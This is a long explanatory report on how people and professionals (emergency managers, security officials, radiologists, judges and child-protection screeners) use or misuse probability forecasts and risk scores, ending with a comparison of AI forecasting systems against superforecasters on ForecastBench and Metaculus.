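### Ninety-six years of elections

This problem can be severe in forecasts of American presidential elections. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long a skilled forecaster would need to outperform a pundit who flips a coin. They made generous assumptions, including that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent. The table shows when the forecaster would have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

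| How often the forecaster is right | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had favoured the winner in three of the previous four elections, which puts it in the 75% row. After one election, a forecaster in that row is ahead of the coin-flipper 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time, and level the rest of the time.

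Comparing two good forecasters takes much longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined a run of elections in which the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89% and a rival always says 85%. It would take 2,588 years for the first to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. A forecast of 89% scores better than 85% only if the favourite wins more than 87% of the time. Because the true rate is only two points higher than that, it takes hundreds of elections to be that sure the favourite's record will exceed 87%.

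Each presidential election also produces 51 results, one for each state and the District of Columbia, which might seem to solve the problem. But polling errors are correlated across states. If the correlation between any two results is r, the formula that Grimmer and colleagues give for the uncertainty implies that N results are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 51 results are worth fewer than five. Even a million county and precinct results would be worth no more than five.

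Andrew Gelman, who helps *The Economist* with its election forecasts, agreed in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that there are too few elections to tell which reasonable forecast is best. But he thought the comparison with coin-flipping was overstated because it counted only who won, while forecasters also predict the vote share. Ronald Reagan's 1984 landslide looked nothing like a coin toss beforehand, and a forecaster who predicted it to within a few points deserves more credit than one who only named the winner.

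A rough calculation supports Gelman's case for judging forecasts by vote share, but the method helps much less when elections are close than when they are landslides. Suppose a forecaster's vote-share predictions are typically off by 2 points, while a rival with no information always predicts 50%. If the winner's share typically differs from 50% by 5 points, the forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better record (in squared errors) after four elections. If the typical difference is 2.5 points, reaching that 95% chance takes 22 elections. Gelman himself notes that most elections since 2000 have been close.

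Gelman also quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who has tested forecasts by the profit or loss of an imaginary trader in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts on election results. The trader starts with a budget and bets according to the model's probabilities. Sethi suspects that a coin-flipper would lose very substantial sums. The test uses the changes in a forecast during a campaign as well as the final number. But the same polling error can affect many of the contracts in one year, so a profit in one or two elections could still be luck.

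Grimmer and colleagues replied that their complaint was about the probabilities. A model can predict vote shares usefully even if no one knows whether the outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Many users see only the probability, so they need evidence that it is accurate, and presidential elections will not provide enough of that evidence in their lifetimes. They can still reject forecasts with obvious faults. Some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016, and Gelman attributes this kind of overconfidence to ignoring the errors that polls share. Donald Trump's win was also 30 times as likely under a forecast that gave him a 30% chance as under one that gave him 1%. A single election can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast, but it cannot be equally strong evidence for a moderate one.

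### After a visible mistake

People may have less confidence in a forecasting system than its record justifies. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some, the task was to forecast how well business school students would do. Participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, along with the results. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's.

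People who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. When the model made a mistake, people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Trust that grows slowly and falls sharply after one mistake can be a reasonable response to a system that claims 90%. In the earlier comparison, each hit multiplied the odds by 1.2 and each miss by 0.4, so one miss cancels about five hits. But this doesn't excuse people who abandoned the model for a person with a worse record, because they had already seen how the two compared.

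The business school forecasts were single figures, so everyone could see how far off each one was. When a forecast is a probability, people may also punish a forecaster who made no mistake, as they did with Collins and Mandel's imaginary financial advisers.

Disagreement with an AI can also make users less sure of themselves. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld in the journal *Decision Support Systems*. After a short conversation with another player in a money-sharing game, 440 people predicted how much that player had given them and said how confident they were. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below each person's prediction. Confidence fell afterwards, and fell most among people who rejected the advice.

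This result contradicts any general claim that a second opinion makes people surer of their own judgment. However, everyone in the experiment received advice that conflicted with their prediction. In everyday use, a system will often agree with its user, and agreement may well raise confidence. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some of the drop in confidence might have come from answering the question a second time.

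Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident. This sensible pattern was weaker among participants whose confidence was a poor guide. Overconfident users can therefore under-rely on advice because they see no reason to follow it.

### Twenty snow forecasts

To test whether trust follows accuracy, researchers need to let people use a system repeatedly and see the results. Short (2026) did this with about 200 students in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. Each student saw 20 snowfall forecasts from imaginary weather services. For each forecast, they decided whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least six inches fell, and then saw how much snow had fallen. Following the forecast was right 70% of the time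 for half of the students and 90% of the time for the others, but they weren't told these figures.

The students learned the error rates fairly well. At the end, those with the less reliable forecasts estimated the error rate at 32% on average, when it was 30%, and those with the more reliable forecasts estimated it at 16%, when it was 10%. The students also reported more trust in the more reliable services.

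Even the 16% was close to a sensible estimate. Someone who starts with no idea of the error rate and sees two errors in 20 forecasts should estimate it at (2 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 14%. For six errors in 20, the same formula gives 32%, which was the students' average. Individual estimates varied a good deal, but the averages don't suggest that students generally trusted the forecasts more than the evidence justified. Skitka's students in the flight simulator also underestimated how reliable their computer aid was.

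Students followed the 90% forecasts about 90% of the time and the 70% forecasts about 85% of the time. Short considers 85% too high, arguing that people should depend on a system in proportion to its reliability. That is a mistake unless users can tell which forecasts are wrong. Users who can't will be right 70% of the time if they follow every 70% forecast, but only 64% of the time if they follow a random 85% of them and go against the rest. If anything, most of these students should have followed the forecasts more.

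One part of the experiment shows unearned trust. For half of the forecasts, students also saw data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction. This data matched the forecast, so it didn't help students tell when the forecast would be wrong. Students trusted these forecasts more when they first read them, and 55% thought the service with the data was more accurate, although the two services were equally reliable. They also made worse decisions with the data. But when they rated each service after its ten forecasts, they trusted the two about equally, so the results may have corrected their first impression.

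A 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Short cites, found that making a system more reliable increased people's trust in it about twice as much as their use of it. Survey responses showing increased trust in a forecaster may therefore exaggerate how much people's decisions have changed.

### When confidence gets ahead

Short's students learned the result of every forecast within moments, and they knew exactly what counted as an error. Most users of probability forecasts wait much longer for results. The table shows how long it takes to collect the 138 cases needed to check the accuracy of 90% forecasts to within 5 percentage points.

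| How often the system gives a 90% forecast | Time to collect 138 cases |
|---|---|
| Every day | 4.5 months |
| Every week | 2.7 years |
| Every year | 138 years |
| Every presidential election | 552 years |

People who check a weather app every morning can learn roughly how accurate it is, and the evidence suggests they are as likely to trust it too little as too much. Confidence in a system is more likely to grow faster than knowledge of its accuracy when results come slowly or never, as with elections and long-range forecasts, or when people judge the system by a fluent explanation instead of its results.

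Even then, most of the confidence may be there from the start. The people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT expected to get 16 right before they began and thought they had got 16.5 right at the end. Short's students said they already trusted weather forecasts "quite a bit". A high starting point may be reasonable for weather forecasts, which have a long public record, but it is harder to justify for a new system. Part of any record also comes from an earlier version of the system, because election forecasters revise their models between elections and AI developers revise theirs much more often. Short cites research showing that users adjust slowly when a system's reliability changes.

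Rare events can make people trust a system too much and then too little. Suppose the shop owner gets a 1% flood forecast every week from a calibrated system. There will probably be no flood in the first year, and the owner may become certain that the forecasts are right, even though a quiet year is much weaker evidence than it seems. But the chance of at least one flood within two years is 65%, and a flood after a 1% forecast looks like a terrible mistake. If exactly one flood occurs in those 104 weeks, the full record still favours a true rate of 1% over a rate of 5% by about 14 to 1. An owner who gives up on the system then has more evidence in the system's favour than after the quiet first year, when the ratio was about 9 to 1.

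## Do professionals handle forecasts and risk scores better?

Many of the experiments on misreading forecasts used students, online volunteers or members of the public. Professionals who work with forecasts make many of the same mistakes, even though they have more practice and more reason to get them right. The mistakes vary by profession. Emergency managers react strongly to a forecast's wording, security officials are too sure of their own estimates, and radiologists are bad at combining an AI system's probabilities with their own. Judges often depart from risk scores for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding them, and child-protection staff have sometimes improved on the scores they received.

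### Emergency managers

In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues (2019) surveyed 231 US county emergency managers, who decide when a flood threat justifies expensive precautions. The respondents were about 17% of those invited. Each saw one of four versions of a hypothetical forecast of a flood threat to a community of 1,000 homes over the next three months. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how acceptable the possible loss was and how likely they would be to activate a costly plan to protect the homes.

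| Wording of the forecast | Loss "not at all acceptable" | Likely to activate the plan (5 or more out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of every 10 homes could be severely damaged | 32% | 68% |
| 0.1 probability that homes could be severely damaged | 13% | 39% |
| 9 out of every 10 homes could be severely damaged | 41% | 69% |
| 0.9 probability that homes could be severely damaged | 21% | 53% |

"1 out of every 10" and "0.1" can describe different events. The first sounds like a forecast that 100 homes will be hit, and the second like a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that will probably not happen. A manager who prepares for the first and not the second may have read both correctly. Wernstedt and colleagues treat the two as the same forecast and attribute the difference in responses to trouble with numbers, suggesting that the zero in "0.1" makes the loss seem less possible. But as with the chance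 of rain, much of the trouble came from unclear wording about which event was being forecast.

It is harder to explain why, with the "out of every 10" wording, managers were almost equally ready to act whether the forecast was for one home in ten or nine in ten. That would be sensible if the plan were worth its cost even for 100 homes, but the survey didn't include the cost. The managers may also have responded to the threat of a destructive flood without paying much attention to the number.

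In another question, some managers chose between a plan that would certainly save 25 of 100 homes and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving all of them. Of these managers, 65% chose the certain plan. Others saw the same options described as certainly losing 75 homes or taking a 75% chance of losing all 100, and only 9% chose the certain plan. Both plans save 25 homes on average, so neither choice is a mistake by itself. But the managers' preference depended on whether they read about homes saved or homes lost, as it does for most people.

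Managers were also much more worried about failing to act than about acting needlessly. Among those who imagined ignoring a forecast and then suffering the flood, 64% gave one of the three most worried answers about their job security, compared with 18% of those who imagined acting on a forecast of a flood that never came.

This kind of worry can change the probability at which a manager acts. Suppose again that protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. The manager also counts blame for a false alarm as an extra cost, a, and blame for a missed flood as an extra cost, b. Acting then costs C + (1 − p) × a on average, and doing nothing costs p × (L + b). The manager should act when

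p > (C + a) / (L + a + b)

If the plan costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, the county's action threshold is 10%. If blame for a missed flood feels as bad to the manager as losing another $10 million, and blame for a false alarm feels as bad as losing $200,000, the manager's own threshold is 1.2 / 20.2, or 5.9%. The manager would therefore act on a forecast of 7%, and an observer could mistake this for over-reliance or an exaggerated fear of small probabilities.

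Most managers said a single false alarm would not make them less willing to act on a forecast. After acting on a forecast of a flood that did not come, 56% thought they would be just as willing to act next time, and 27% more willing. But 48% of those asked about a manager in another county expected that person to become less willing. People tend to give flattering answers about themselves, so their predictions about others may be more accurate.

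Perhaps few managers use long-range forecasts. In an earlier survey of 48 emergency managers in Oregon, by two of the same researchers, only two had used seasonal climate forecasts to help them decide to act before a flood season. Not using these forecasts is under-reliance only if they are good enough to be useful, and their skill is modest to moderate in some regions.

### Security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They gave 63,130 estimates of the probability that statements were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some of these estimates were forecasts.

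The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

The officials had some knowledge, because the statements to which they gave higher probabilities were true more often. In terms of Murphy's formula, their estimates had resolution, but their calibration error was at least 0.03 larger, since their score was 0.280 and uncertainty can't be more than 0.25. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had moved every estimate closer to 50%.

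The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they read was true. Some judged the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs of questions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%.

When 775 members of the public took the same survey as one group of officials, the two groups were about equally overconfident. Lack of feedback may partly explain the officials' overconfidence, since most security organisations do not systematically collect data on their staff's errors. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), but they would still have done better by answering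 50% every time.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that its analysts were underconfident. Those analysts had more time than the officials who gave quick answers to Friedman's survey, and they were writing for real readers. Friedman's results therefore apply best to officials' first impressions, which still matter because officials often have to decide quickly.

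The officials in Friedman's study made their own estimates without seeing anyone else's, so the study doesn't directly show how they would read a forecast. But overconfidence would probably make them less willing to listen to one. An official who is 90% sure of something will see little reason to move towards a system's estimate of 55%, even though these officials were right only about 57% of the time when they said 90%.

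Friedman advises officials to apply the same correction to other people's advice, treating a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%. This is sensible for a colleague's first impression but would be a mistake with a well-calibrated system. Reading such a system's 90% forecasts as 60% would double the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18.

Many intelligence analysts avoid stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that this makes a guess look scientific and encourages leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 officials and about 1,450 members of the public. Participants read about proposed military actions, such as a raid to rescue three hostages in Syria, with the chances given in either words or numbers.

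If anything, numbers made officials more cautious. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 when they read words and 4.52 when they read numbers. Support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group, who judged three different actions, numbers made no clear difference to overall support. Neither group's results supported the fear that numbers lead officials to rush into action.

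One possible reason is that numbers are easier to combine. In one version of the raid, the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them back alive. The numerical version gave these chances as 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 52% chance of a successful rescue, which is less promising than the words sound. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they point out that more caution is not always better.

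Numbers had a drawback when officials made their own estimates. Those who used percentages gave answers that were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who chose from seven phrases, and the percentage group's Brier scores were 14% worse. The difference came mainly from the least accurate participants. Among the more accurate half, participants did equally well with numbers and words.

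Experts may have personal reasons to avoid numbers too. At the Harvard Kennedy School panel, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified superforecasters, said that well-known experts have little to gain from explicit forecasts. They can lose status if they are wrong, and at best they keep the status they have. Vague language protects them, but it keeps them from building a record that would show users how far to trust them.

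### Radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) tested how 227 radiologists used an AI system's probabilities when judging chest X-rays of past patients. For some cases the radiologists saw the AI's probability that each of several conditions was present, and for some they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five senior chest specialists as the right answer.

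The AI distinguished cases with a condition from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the patient's clinical history moved their answers 4% closer to the specialists'.

The AI's predictions had no effect on radiologists' performance on average, but they had some large effects in opposite directions. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a probability close to zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the scale. The additional information should not have made them worse, because someone who combined the evidence correctly could ignore an unhelpful prediction.

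Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two errors, using a model of how people combine evidence:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d

Odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own view (d = 1). The radiologists gave their own view almost full weight (d = 0.88) but gave the AI's evidence much less (b = 0.26).

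Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that multiplies the odds by six. The odds should rise from 3:7 to 18:7, which is a probability of 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would only reach 43%. They call this under-reliance "automation neglect".

The loss of accuracy came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make them less accurate, since moving part of the way towards the right answer is still an improvement.

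For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is well above 10%. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and the AI's lower estimate may mean the shadow is less worrying than it looks. Suppose the radiologist should therefore lower the odds by 40%, which would reduce the estimate to 29%. A radiologist who treats the 30% as new evidence, with the weights above, would instead raise the estimate to 50%.

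Trusting the AI more would make this worse. If the radiologist gave full weight to both the AI and their own view but still counted the shadow twice, the estimate would rise to 72%. The same person can therefore give an AI's output too little weight in one case and move too far towards what it seems to indicate in another.

The data fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who did not, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers also divided the assessments by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent:

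| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, but may go too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by how common each kind of case was, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues found that it was usually best for either the AI or a radiologist to judge a case alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, radiologists would handle at most 51% of cases, even if a missed diagnosis was extremely harmful, and would judge most of those without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would make sense for them to use the AI much more often.

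These results are averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no clear difference. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and the experiment did not test whether long experience or feedback would help. A better model might not solve the problem, since radiologists could still give its predictions too little weight and count the same evidence twice.

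*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares these data with a new experiment on AI advice. In both, people gave the AI too little weight even though it was often more accurate than they were. The paper's estimates also suggest that people gave the AI more weight when they believed it was more accurate, so some under-reliance may come from mistaken beliefs about its accuracy.

People can give advice too little weight on average and still follow some bad advice, so these findings don't necessarily contradict the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that doctors were much less accurate when an AI's diagnosis was wrong than when it was right, but still about as accurate as doctors with no AI. The AI may simply have made its errors on harder cases. Radiologists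 in that study relied on the AI less than other doctors did and were less affected by its mistakes.

Radiologists may also change how they use a system over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans from a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The tool gave a yes or a no instead of a probability. The 389 radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

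The drop could mean that radiologists learned how good the tool was, or that they stopped checking it. Which is more likely depends on how many of its flags were wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled results for similar tools, which catch 88% of clots and wrongly flag 14% of patients without one. If 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients have a clot, such a tool would flag 88 of them and 126 of the other 900. Only 41% of its flags would be right, so accepting 88% of them would be serious over-reliance. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1.3% of patients without a clot, about 12% of its flags would be false, and rejecting 12% could be exactly right.

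Patient death rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the tool, which is somewhat reassuring, but death rates are too crude a measure to settle the question. The averages also hide large differences between radiologists. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their skills or patients differed greatly, some of them must have been giving the tool too much or too little weight.

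### Judges

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Supporters hoped the scores would let judges jail fewer people without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and stress that the effects depend on how judges use the scores.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without cash bail became the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, but judges could override it by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson found that the law substantially changed the kind of bail judges set, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat.

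In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges were explicitly told that the scores were meant to reduce prison populations, according to a summary of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021).

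Much of this apparent under-reliance may be disagreement about what sentencing is for. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so a defendant's age can both raise the risk score and strongly support leniency.

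Suppose a judge would imprison a 40-year-old whose chance of reoffending is above 30%, but a 19-year-old only if it is above 50%. The judge would then imprison a 40-year-old with a 35% risk and release a 19-year-old with a 45% risk. A researcher who counted departures from the score would conclude that the judge had ignored it, but the judge may have believed both numbers. To find out, researchers would have to ask judges for their own risk estimates as well as record their sentences.

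In before-and-after studies like the one in Kentucky, other changes in the courts can be mistaken for the effect of a score. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this by giving the judge a risk score in about half of the cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others later examined whether the score made those decisions more accurate. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. But the trial made a comparison possible. For each group of cases,

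needless cash bail = defendants who would behave without it − defendants released without it who behave

The number of defendants who would behave without cash bail is unknown, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 680 without cash bail, of whom 565 behave and 115 do not. With the score, the judge releases 700, of whom 580 behave and 120 do not. The judge with the score therefore makes 15 fewer needless demands for cash bail but five more mistaken releases, which is ten fewer mistakes overall.

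In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement. They also estimated that always following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own, partly because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily. The judge therefore had good reason to depart from some recommendations. In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, most of the radiologists would have done better to copy the AI. The trial result comes from one county, though, and the judge saw scores in only some cases, so what the judge learned from them could have influenced decisions in the other cases.

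### Child-protection staff

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners receive a score from 1 to 20 for the child's predicted risk of later harm or removal from home. The score is based on government records about the family, while the screener also hears the caller's account.

In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a technical fault that gave screeners the wrong score in some cases. They compared the scores screeners saw with those the system should have shown. Screeners were paying attention to the scores, because their decisions had moved closer to them after the county introduced the system. But screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

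This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a system's mistakes in real work. The screeners didn't need to know about the fault, because they could notice when a score was low but the family's records or the caller's account suggested serious danger. However, unlike in an experiment, the fault didn't affect cases at random, and large errors would be easier to notice than small ones. The screeners also didn't catch every error.

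Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial in which child-protection teams could see an algorithm's score for some reports but not others. When teams could see the score, roughly 30% fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. Access to the score also narrowed racial differences in how often the agency became involved with families.

The teams did not make children safer simply by investigating those with the highest scores. The researchers analyzed notes from the teams' discussions and suggest that the score let teams concentrate on other details of the report. If that is right, a measure of how closely staff followed the score would have missed most of its benefit. Serious injuries are rare, so the size of the reduction in injuries is uncertain. The explanation is less certain than the finding that children were safer.

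### Why the results differ

Outside information explains part of the contrast between screeners and radiologists. Screeners had heard an account that the algorithm did not use, so they could check its score independently. Radiologists had clinical histories in some cases, which helped, but most of what they knew came from the same X-ray the AI used. Much of what looked like confirmation was therefore the same evidence counted twice. Professionals have the best grounds for overriding a system when they can name a fact it did not have.

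Feedback also differs between jobs. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, while security officials may wait years to find out or never do. Wernstedt and colleagues cite older studies in which weather forecasters were better with probabilities than the public, though people who are good with numbers may also be more likely to become forecasters.

Judges and screeners get one-sided feedback. If a judge releases someone who commits a crime, everyone may hear about it, but nobody finds out whether a person the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Screeners likewise learn less about families they do not investigate. A person could make these decisions for 20 years and still have a poor idea of how often a high score is right.

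One-sided feedback also leads to one-sided blame. The formula for the emergency manager also applies to a judge, with jail in place of flood protection. A judge who expects much more blame for a crime by someone they released than for jailing someone harmless will jail people at a lower probability of crime than the law's aims would justify. This could help explain why Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits, although Stevenson's data cannot show what they were thinking. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the Harvard Kennedy School panel, wants people to remain responsible for the decisions that follow from a forecast. But if they do, fear of blame will affect how they use it.

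The format of the score probably matters too, but the studies don't isolate its effect. The radiologists who underweighted the AI saw probabilities, while those in the mammography experiment and the blood clot study saw a category or a yes-or-no answer. Kentucky's judges saw "low", "moderate" or "high", and Allegheny's screeners saw a rank from 1 to 20.

A risk category can hide the probability behind it, which is what a professional most needs to know. Suppose 2% of all defendants commit a violent crime before trial, and 8% of those labeled "high risk" do. The label is accurate in that these defendants are four times as likely as average to commit a violent crime, but 92% of them will not. A judge might jail one of them because he wrongly thinks "high risk" means more likely than not, or because he knows it means 8% and has set a very low threshold for jail. Since the decision is the same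 either way, we cannot tell from court records which mistake, if any, the judge has made.

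## What happens when AI systems forecast world events for people?

People who wanted a careful probability for a political or economic question used to need a team of human forecasters or a prediction market that covered it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI system for the chance that colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. For $8, the system answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources. Such a system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through searching, weighing evidence and choosing a probability.

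The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Their track record provides much less evidence about their accuracy on rare or distant events, and there is also less evidence on how people use the forecasts.

### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction platforms. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. The leading system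 came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

"Parity" here means that the institute could not detect a difference. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the scores on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special preparation a little over 61.

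Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human score was out of date. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal work. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that round to have the same flaw if the humans again forecast only once.

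Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by having humans and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question against the humans |
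|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The human lead was too small to distinguish from chance in both 2026 tournaments. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for spring was −4.87 to 2.37, which allows for a modest advantage on either side. Individual professionals did better against the bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four did so in summer.

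Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, are noisier. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer cup on 20 August. But one of Preseen's systems had been in 40th place earlier in the same contest, so a single season is weak evidence about any one forecaster.

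In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The evidence that they equal the best humans is stronger than the evidence that they beat them. Alexander also notes that systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are often the questions decision-makers want answered.

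### Forecasting or copying the market?

Entrants get a recent market price before they answer ForecastBench's market questions, as the superforecasters did in 2024. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that copies accurate market prices will therefore appear to be good at forecasting.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that on 11 August 2026, an entrant who just submitted the price it had seen would have scored 70.9 on market questions. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

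In a stricter test of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The test was a little harsh because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price entrants had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Others had singled out those two before Dominus did the analysis, and when tested on their own, both did better against the market than chance would easily explain. Their forecasts may therefore contain information missing from the market price, unlike those of most entrants.

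Much of the accuracy of simpler systems also comes from the price. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time, but these models had no access to news, and a specialised system would presumably do better.

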